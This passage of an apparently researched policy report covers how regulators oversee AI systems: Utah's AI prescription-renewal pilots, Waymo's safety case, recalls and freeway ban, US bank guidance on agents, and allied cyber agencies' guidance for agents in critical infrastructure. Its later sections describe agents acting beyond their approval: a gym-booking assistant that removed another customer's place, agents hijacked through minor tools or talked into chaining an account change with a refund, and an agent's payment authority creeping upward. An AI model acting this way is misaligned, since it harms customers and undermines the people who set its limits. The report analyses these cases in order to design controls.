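Doctronic and the state reply that the existing system harms people too. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, according to an estimate in the office's memo, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone who runs out of blood pressure pills in the meantime may go without. The memo cites estimates that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 US deaths and $100–300 billion in avoidable costs a year. The company's founders call the status quo "the biggest risk" in a blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*.

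The comparison with existing care is reasonable, but the national figures are weak evidence of what faster renewals would achieve. People also stop taking drugs because of forgetfulness, side effects or cost. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and that share includes cost. A fair estimate of the benefit would count how many Doctronic patients would otherwise have gone without their medication. About three months after launch, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

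Ordinary renewals can also be less careful than the board's letter implies. The office's memo says that clinicians covering for colleagues often work through queues of requests with little review of each one. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill, in some cases for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. The office concedes, however, that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that past test results matter most in chronic disease. A study could test both sides' claims by comparing the AI's renewals with ordinary renewals for similar patients, counting missed doses as well as harm from the drugs.

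### The Food and Drug Administration

Utah cannot waive federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, which include some software. Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate through licensing. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points to a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe with state approval. The bill would seem unnecessary if federal law already allowed this, so the legal position is at best unsettled.

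The FDA had signalled by July that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilots can continue, but the companies have little lasting security because the agency could change its mind. Without FDA intervention, Utah's office, which wants to encourage innovation as well as protect the public, has most of the responsibility for judging whether the software is safe.

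### Where the pilots stand

Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after launch, and physicians were authorising every renewal. Its initial 12 months ended in October 2026. In late October, the office's FAQ still said that the office would decide on any extension and would have to approve any move to phase two.

Nolla's pilot began on 5 October with a stage in which two physicians approve each prescription. Two months later, it is probably still in that stage. Two other pilots announced the same day, August AI's for renewals and Expect Fitness's for pelvic floor physical therapy, also begin with clinicians reviewing the AI's decisions. The FAQ doesn't give Legion Health's current stage.

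## Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service. A mistake by one of its cars can kill a passenger, a cyclist or a road worker within seconds. Waymo therefore needs state permits, must report crashes and is subject to federal recalls. Extensive public data on its safety suggest that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. California nevertheless barred the cars from its freeways in November 2026 because of a fault that hardly shows in those data.

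### A narrower task and a way to stop

A Waymo car is an AI agent too, but unlike a programming agent with a command line, it can do little except steer, accelerate, brake and signal. Engineers also define in advance its operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions in which it may drive. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in Waymo's safety data drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand.

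When a car's software can't handle a situation, the car can also stop and contact a remote worker for help. This usually works for one car on a quiet street, but it worked badly in San Francisco in December 2025, when a substation fire knocked out the traffic lights. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation, many Waymo cars stopped at once and overwhelmed the remote staff. Cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. People had to clear about 60 of them from the roads manually.

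### Who can give and withdraw permission

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and carrying the public. It also approves where the cars may drive. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* illustrates both agencies' roles. The DMV approved a larger operating area in November 2025, and Waymo then asked the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan, which it did in August 2026. Cities have no such power, and a state senator complained about this in Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

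A company can lose its permission entirely. In 2023 a car from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise has since lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly.

In April 2026, the DMV gained a milder power than full suspension. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that new rules let the DMV impose targeted restrictions on a fleet and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. Sierra Daily News reports that emergency officials can also temporarily close an area to driverless cars, and that a company whose cars enter it may have its permit restricted or suspended. Regulators can use a targeted restriction sooner than a full suspension because it stops the dangerous driving without ending the whole service.

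Federal regulators act mostly after the cars are on the road. US carmakers have traditionally self-certified that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls. Unlike the DMV, it has authority nationwide.

### What the safety case argues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim in Waymo's safety case is that its cars can drive without a human and without "unreasonable risk". To support this claim, the company divides up the possible hazards, sets criteria for acceptable performance and tests each new version of the software against those criteria. The tests cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how Waymo runs the service. The safety case also includes an independent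 analysis of whether this process is suitable.

Waymo says its crash record can check this argument afterward but cannot replace it, because someone has to decide whether new software is safe before it drives on public roads. The argument also needs new evidence when the cars' use changes. When freeway rides began in November 2025, the Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann told reporters that collisions there are more severe and that construction and police activity can be different, as Baron reports. Waymo had therefore identified the hazards that later got its cars banned, but it probably overestimated how well the cars could handle them.

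### How a software recall works

In a recall, a manufacturer formally tells NHTSA that its vehicles have a safety defect and how it will fix them. If the defect is in software, the cars don't have to be taken to a garage. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of one such recall.

In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. A Waymo committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made some operational changes. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

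The company began installing new software on 16 June and finished on 29 June. Waymo owns every car, so it had no outside owners to notify. The filing says Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July. The filing lists what the update was meant to improve, such as recognising construction zones and slowing down near them, but gives no test results.

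Waymo has filed recalls both after repairing a defect and before it had a repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that started moving again before a school bus had finished loading or unloading. Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo filed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that slowed but didn't stop for flooded lanes. Waymo had no finished remedy for this defect in spring 2026. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps in the meantime, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing the actual remedy.

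Quick installation is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the repair works. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the school bus update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### How Waymo gets to 82% fewer injury crashes

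By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 182 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. There were 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Both comparisons count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

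To build the human benchmark, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then adjusts for unreported crashes. A federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so 68 reported injury crashes represent about 100 in total. Finally, it gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

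Without the correction for unreported human crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%. The uncorrected comparison would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report every crash with an alleged injury.

| | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
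| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. San Francisco's 90% therefore reflects the benchmark there more than better driving by Waymo's cars.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, checked the comparison another way, with support from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless-car companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its rate of crashes with a known injury was 81% lower.

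The 81% and 82% reductions are similar even though the methods behind them differ. Teoh and colleagues, who work outside Waymo, put the human injury rate at only 1.49 per million miles, less than half of Waymo's figure for human drivers. Their stricter selection also lowered the rate for Waymo's cars. They counted only 14 Waymo crashes with injuries and couldn't tell whether anyone was hurt in another seven. If every Waymo and human crash with unknown injuries did hurt someone, the reduction would still be large, at about 75%.

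### What the comparison leaves out

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, since nearly half of the 64 Waymo vehicles had nobody inside to get hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain most of the reduction.

The average for human drivers includes drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. It is the right benchmark for judging whether replacing today's traffic with Waymo cars would reduce injuries, but a regulator might reasonably ask for more, such as a car that does as well as a sober and attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than that of human drivers does not by itself make a deployment safe. They also note that outsiders depend on Waymo for mileage data, since no national rule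 requires companies to report it.

The 82% figure covers only surface streets, because Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Of the figure's omissions, freeways matter most for what happened in November. The figure also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo vehicle, so it excludes incidents in which a car drives through a construction zone and narrowly misses a worker, or blocks an ambulance.

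### Why deaths are harder to compare

A common benchmark is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate in 2013. By the rule of three, which divides 3 by the benchmark rate, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million required with no deaths, but its safety page groups deaths with serious injuries, and the company says it hasn't driven enough to judge deaths separately. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

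The answer depends on the benchmark here too. The 1.09 figure counts people killed on all US roads, including freeways. On the non-freeway roads that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. With that rate as the benchmark, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Waymo has updated its software many times, which weakens both calculations.

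Waymo also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about how the software handles the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have, but it can't reveal mistakes that people rarely make, such as following other robotaxis into a closed lane.

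### The freeway closures of November 2026

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Officers had to block it with their own vehicles, according to Freedom Bunker.

Waymo narrowed its freeway operations on 6 November to keep its cars away from closures, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports from the recall filing that Waymo then added restrictions, which covered every car by 11 November. That day the DMV barred Waymo from driving without a human on any California freeway, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety's (2026) *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after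 ban in California* reports that Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets on the same day. The DMV's order became public on 17 November.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned a car that correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic, lost sight of the officer behind passing vehicles, then drove on and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes and had no fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, besides the three on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury.

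Waymo was already restricting its own cars when the DMV issued its order, but the company now has to convince the DMV that its repair is good enough before returning to California freeways. In June, Waymo had made that judgment itself. The DMV says the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the ban "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and welcomed it, WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports.

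### The same fault in every car

Both the 82% reduction and the ban can be justified. Even if all 11 autumn incidents had injured someone and Waymo had added them to its record, the reduction would still have been 81%. Driverless cars can have a serious weakness in a rare situation without much effect on an average over hundreds of millions of miles.

Waymo's cars run closely related software, so a mistake by one is likely to be repeated by others, whereas one human driver misreading a row of cones doesn't make thousands of others likely to misread it. Waymo's accounts of the spring and autumn incidents describe 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones, 18 of them on four days. If workers had been standing in those lanes on 18 May, seven cars could have hit them before anyone at Waymo understood the problem.

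This fault should be measured by how often a car enters a closure when it meets one, not by miles driven. Eleven entries would be about one in 900 if the fleet met 10,000 closures in the autumn, but about one in 45 if it met 500. Waymo does not appear to have published how many closures its cars met.

Because the cars run identical software, a company can also correct or restrict all of them within days, which nobody can do with human drivers. But a bad fix spreads just as quickly, so it makes sense to try a new version on a few cars first and keep the others off the freeway until the new version has encountered enough closures.

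On 30 November Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on the fix, and as of early December the California ban appears to remain in force. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. By the rule of three, those cars would have to meet about 3,000 closures without an error to show that the new software enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures. Any closure where the specialist had to take over to keep the car out should count as an error.

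## United States bank rules that leave agents out

In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators in the United States revised their guidance on how banks should check the models they rely on, and left AI agents out of it. The regulators are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Banks were already using agents. Saxena's Responsible AI Institute article, *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, describes agents carrying out payments, routing credit decisions and managing purchasing at global banks, payment networks and lenders. In November the OCC gave its examiners a guide that covers agents but creates no new requirements.

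### How banks check a model

Bank regulators define a model as a method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk management means limiting the harm when that number is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how banks do this.

A bank keeps an inventory of its models, with enough detail to understand the risk of each. It normally validates a model before first use by checking that the design makes sense and comparing the outputs with actual outcomes. If the model predicts loan defaults, the bank could compare its predictions for three-year-old loans with the defaults that occurred. Reviewers who are independent of the builders and senior enough to force changes question the work. Regulators call this "effective challenge". The bank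 then monitors the model in use, because a model built during a boom may fail in a recession.

A model gets more scrutiny if a lot of business depends on it or it serves an important purpose. For a minor model, a bank may do little more than list it, check its performance and watch for conditions that would make it important. If the bank wants to use a model for something new, the guidance recommends considering more analysis and reviewing the existing controls.

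### The third footnote

The April guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2, replaced 2011 guidance and is meant mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its third footnote excludes agentic AI and generative AI, which produces text or images. The only stated reason is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them through its own risk management. The guidance still covers an older kind of AI model that scores card payments for fraud.

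SR 26-2 isn't binding even on the models it covers, so the exclusion of agents matters less than it might seem. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from poor control of model risk. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks must still deal with the risks of agents. Banks lack a shared description of how to do this. Another American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers have to work it out for themselves.

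The regulators did not present the exclusion as permanent. In *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), which issued the same guidance, the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Two weeks later Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for a review of whether its AI guidance was "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* quotes her as expecting "other risk-management and governance practices" to support the use of agents in the meantime.

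### What regulators have done since April

Examiners began questioning banks about AI before they had any guidance on agents. By June the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks where they used AI in higher-risk work and whether they had "kill switches", according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October all three regulators were asking how banks limit, approve, audit and shut down agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both articles rely on unnamed sources.

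On 4 November the OCC (2026) published its framework for examiners. It uses the term "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI, which includes ordinary systems. The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists reversibility, autonomy and permissions among the factors examiners may consider.

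The OCC's framework has four illustrative risk tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top tier and agents' messages to customers in the second. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the lowest tier as human-controlled systems that expose no customer or financial data.

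The framework leaves banks a lot of freedom. It mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), and it covers only OCC-supervised banks. Mayer Brown calls the OCC the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI. Later in November, the FDIC asked for comments on its technology examinations, including how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

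The EU's AI Act already applies some general rules to banks, and European supervisors have concentrated on recovery. Khaleej Times reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans in case AI disrupts financial markets.

### Why an agent is hard to validate

Suppose a bank has an agent like the furniture shop's, but for fees and card charges. It uses the bank's refund policy to recommend an amount, and that is all it can do. The bank validates the agent in January. In March the vendor replaces the language model. In April a manager rewrites the prompt, the text that tells the model how to do the job. In May an engineer adds a tool for changing customers' account details, and in June someone updates the refund policy. By then the bank is running a different system from the one it validated.

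The older method allows for model changes, but it works best when they are occasional and the bank knows about them. Saxena reports that banks were least prepared for vendor updates they had not heard about. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating such a system once may not be enough. A bank could rerun a fixed set of test cases after every change if its contract requires the vendor to announce updates.

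An agent also gives the bank more to test than a default model does. A default model produces one number per borrower, which the bank can eventually check against whether the borrower defaulted. An agent produces a sequence of actions. With six tools and eight steps, there are 6^8, or about 1.7 million, possible sequences of tool calls, even before counting different amounts and accounts, so the bank can test only a tiny fraction of them.

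Checking each action separately doesn't solve this. The refund agent might have permission both to change the account that receives a customer's refunds and to issue refunds. A thief who persuades it to do one and then the other gets the money. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that ordinary access controls miss such combinations because they judge one request at a time. Tallam's proposed checks also consider what the agent has already done in the session. The bank could then block any refund if the agent had just changed the account receiving it.

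### How a refund agent gains authority

Saxena gives the clearest account of authority creep in banking. Payment agents began by flagging unusual transactions for a person to handle. Banks then relaxed the confirmation requirements because the agents were reliable, raised the limits to save money, and connected more software for new uses. Although "no one made the decision at all," as Saxena writes, the banks ended up with high-risk agents that they still governed like the cautious pilots of 18 months earlier.

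It is unclear how common authority creep is. Saxena draws on conversations with banks and payment networks but names none and gives no numbers. The institute has developed a risk classification tool to address the problem. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) call authority creep one of the dominant failures in practice, but they cite Saxena's article as their evidence.

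The invented refund agent shows how it can happen. Suppose it handles 400 requests a day.

| Month | What the agent may do | How the change happened | Most it can pay in a day without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Recommend refunds | A risk committee approved it | $0 |
| July | Pay up to $50 per request | A manager saw that clerks accepted nearly every recommendation | $20,000 |
| November | Pay up to $500 per request | An engineer changed a setting to clear a backlog | $200,000 |

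The manager and the engineer each had a sensible reason, but nobody decided that the agent should be able to pay out $200,000 a day by itself. The evidence for the last step was also weak. If clerks had checked 3,000 recommendations and only 60 were for more than $50, finding no errors in those 60 would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 5% on recommendations above $50, by the rule of three.

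An inventory could have caught the change in July if it recorded the agent's payment limit, its tools and the person who approved them. Software could compare the agent's inventory entry with its live settings every night and report that an agent approved only to recommend refunds was now paying them. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC suggests an inventory of permissions and limits that a bank can test. The OCC also says a bank may treat activity outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable.

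A threshold would also have triggered a review of the July change. The bank could require a new review before an agent can pay more than $10,000 a day without a person's approval. The threshold has to count all the authority gained since the last full review. If the bank reviewed only single increases of more than 50%, six increases of exactly 50% would raise a $50 limit to about $570 without any review.

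A nightly comparison finds the change only after someone has made it. The payment system could prevent the change by enforcing a daily cap that the agent's own team cannot raise. Joshi and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, using a formal policy language in which raising an agent's limit could require approval from a higher authority. SR 26-2's advice on minor models that become important would also have pointed the bank towards a new review, but the third footnote excludes the agent.

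### Knight Capital's $460 million loss

A limit is little use if nothing happens when a system exceeds it. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of uncontrolled trading. The software was ordinary automation. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers, explains in detail how it failed.

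Knight was preparing its order router, the software that sends orders to exchanges, for a new trading programme. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

When the market opened, the setting switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted them and did not retest Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending orders. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

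Staff had a chance to prevent this, because Knight's system sent them 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, starting at about 8:01 that morning. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

The SEC's market-access rule, which first took effect in July 2011, already required brokers to have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were accumulating, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits, send automatic alerts or keep up when trading was heavy.

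If Knight had built its $6.65 billion of positions at an even pace over the 45 minutes, it would have added about $2.5 million a second and passed its $2 million limit in under a second, too fast for an employee watching a screen to stop it. Knight lost about 7% of the value of the positions. If an automatic stop had held them to $2 million, a 7% loss would have been about $140,000.

The rule therefore required the right control, but Knight did not have it. The chief executive's annual certification did not help either, because it omitted any statement that the controls complied with the rule. Knight settled in October 2013 without admitting or denying most of the findings. It paid $12 million in the first SEC enforcement action under the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The rule may still have led other brokers to install automatic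 stops and avoid similar losses. But regulators can't rely on a written description of a control, and should ask to see the control stop a test order.

Knight's router repeated one mistake until the total was enormous. An agent could be harder to stop because it can make many different mistakes, each too small to exceed a limit on single payments. The refund agent therefore needs a cap on its daily total as well as on each refund.

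### Should regulators wait?

The best argument for waiting is that bank guidance lasts a long time. The 2011 guidance stayed in place for 15 years, and detailed instructions for today's agents could be out of date within a year. Banks also use AI to detect fraud and defend against cyberattacks, so rules that discourage its use could weaken those protections. The FDIC says banks may need flexibility to test new tools before fully integrating them into critical production systems. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, JPMorgan Chase asks for concrete descriptions of good practice that don't prescribe technical methods too tightly. It also notes that some controls depend on what outside suppliers can provide.

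Banks are already using agents, which is the main argument against waiting. Michael Woodbridge of the accounting firm Grant Thornton told Reuters that AI adoption often outpaces banks' ability to put controls in place, as Khaleej Times reports. A failure could also hurt customers and other banks. FedScoop reports that Senator Ruben Gallego has warned that agents searching for risk could set off a bank run. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged regulators to reverse recent limits on examiners' enforcement powers. Reversing them would also make it easier for examiners to act when a bank gives poor answers about its agents.

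Some of the evidence for urgency is weaker. One of the American Banker articles cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. But few people used generative AI in 2021, so almost any number of lawsuits in 2025 would have been a huge percentage increase.

Rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe how banks should validate a language model, but regulators could still require a named owner for each agent, an up-to-date list of its permissions and a payment cap that the agent cannot change, because none of these depends on which model the bank uses. The market-access rule requires limits on orders, whatever software produces them, and a binding rule for bank agents could do the same for payments. Complying would take banks time and money, but regulators could exempt agents that cannot move money or change customers' records.

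## Government guidance for agents in critical infrastructure

United States bank regulators left agents out of their April 2026 guidance. Later that month, cyber security agencies from five allied countries released a guide entirely about agents, written partly for operators of critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport systems. The guide is voluntary and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It doesn't define "low-risk", so a company that wants an agent to run its pumps must decide for itself whether that task qualifies.

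### What the allied agencies ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Edwards (2026) reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* that the NSA announced the guidance on 30 April 2026.

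The agencies sort the risks into five groups. Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In one scenario, a purchasing agent can use a company's email, contracts and financial systems, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can approve payments. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy" because someone with little authority tricks it into using its own. Design and configuration risks include checking an agent's permissions only at startup, which lets it keep using a permission that should have lapsed.

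Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to keep a server running might disable security updates because they require a restart. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a real but minor case in which an AI assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not reverse the removal.

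Structural risks come from errors spreading between connected agents and tools. Accountability risks arise when investigators can't tell which agent caused a mistake, for example when several agents have each handled part of a payment.

Many of the controls the agencies recommend are enforced limits. Each agent should have its own identity, credentials that expire when the job ends, a list of approved tools, and no ability to alter its logs. A person should approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions those are. The agencies also recommend gradually giving an agent more freedom and reducing it after failures.

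The agencies' advice is not entirely consistent. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but they also recommend that high-stakes actions require both a person's approval and agreement among several agents. They may mean that a dangerous action can turn up within a routine task. However, a company could also read the passage as permission to use agents for dangerous work as long as somebody signs off.

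The guidance also covers defence, where, according to its introduction, agents already operate. It does not discuss weapons and has no separate rules for military use, so its advice on credentials is the same for military and civilian organisations.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a shorter companion with a more practical test. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that, before deploying an agent, an organisation should know who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. If the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what the agent does, the NCSC considers the agent not ready to deploy.

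### Why pumps and switches are different

Operational technology is the hardware and software, such as a pump's controller or a railway's signals, that monitor and control physical processes. A waterworks may keep the same controller for 15 or 20 years and change its software only during a planned shutdown. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* notes that essential services used to upgrade in predictable cycles of planning, testing and gradual integration, and that AI is arriving faster. A supplier could replace an agent's model several times between shutdowns.

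The priorities also differ from those of an office, because safety and continuous supply come before secrecy. A bank that suspects a break-in may shut down a system to protect customers' data, but a water company usually can't, because people still need water. The Australian Signals Directorate's new general security framework, ASD Essentials, has a separate chapter on operational technology, according to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026).

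A wrong command can also break equipment. If a valve suddenly stops the water in a pipe, the pressure rises by roughly ρ × a × Δv, where ρ is the density of water, a is the speed of the pressure wave and Δv is how much the water slows down. In a steel main, ρ is 1,000 kg per cubic metre and a is about 1,000 metres a second. Stopping water moving at 1 metre a second therefore adds about 1,000,000 pascals, or 10 bar, which can burst an old pipe. The water company would then have to dig up the street to repair it, whereas PocketOS could restore its database from a copy.

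### An agent for a water plant

Suppose a town's waterworks wants an agent to control the pumps that fill its storage tank. The tank holds 2,000 cubic metres, and the town uses 250 an hour. The agent would read the tank level, the weather forecast and electricity prices, and try to keep the tank between 40% and 90% full as cheaply as possible.

The agencies advise considering simpler solutions for repetitive tasks, so under their guidance the waterworks would first ask whether it needs an agent. An ordinary program can run the pumps whenever electricity is cheap and the tank has room. An agent is worth considering only if it does something that program can't, such as taking account of engineers' maintenance notes.

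If the waterworks still wants one, the answer depends on what the agent may do:

| Proposed task | Does the guidance support it? | What the operator must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Read the tank level and report problems | Yes, with logs the agent can't alter | Whether the plant's data is too sensitive to share with an AI supplier |
| Suggest tomorrow's pumping schedule | Yes, if a person approves it | Whether that person really checks it |
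| Change pump speeds within fixed limits | Unclear | Whether the limits make the task low-risk |
| Change those limits or disable a safety cut-out | No | Nothing |

Changing pump speeds is hard to classify because it can go wrong both slowly and quickly. If the agent wrongly stops the pumps when the tank is half full, the town has four hours of water left, which is enough time for someone to notice. But a sudden stop can send a pressure surge through the pipes within seconds, and by then an approval step can't help. The pump's own controller has to limit how quickly the speed can change. The agencies clearly call for limits that an agent can't override, but only the plant's engineers can work out what this limit should be.

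The operator must also decide which changes need a person's approval. The agencies' examples are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records, which offer little guidance on controlling a pump. If every adjustment needed approval, an agent that adjusted the pumps every 15 minutes would generate 96 requests a day, which would probably cause approval fatigue. The waterworks could instead have a person approve one schedule each day and set the harness to require further approval only for departures from it above a set amount.

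The agencies also recommend that agents stop and call a person when they are uncertain. At a waterworks, stopping isn't always safe, because the tank will eventually empty if the pumps stay off and can overflow if they stay on. The agent has to hand control back to the ordinary program, which must still work after months of disuse. The agencies recommend that systems keep some functions when others fail, but the waterworks has to design and test the handover.

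The agencies also don't say how good a record the agent needs before it gets more freedom, whereas Utah set numbers for its prescribing pilots. If the agent makes 96 changes a day, about a month without an error would show, by the rule of three, that fewer than one change in 1,000 is wrong. But a month in summer is little evidence of how the agent would handle frozen pipes in January, so the waterworks should probably wait a year before giving it more freedom.

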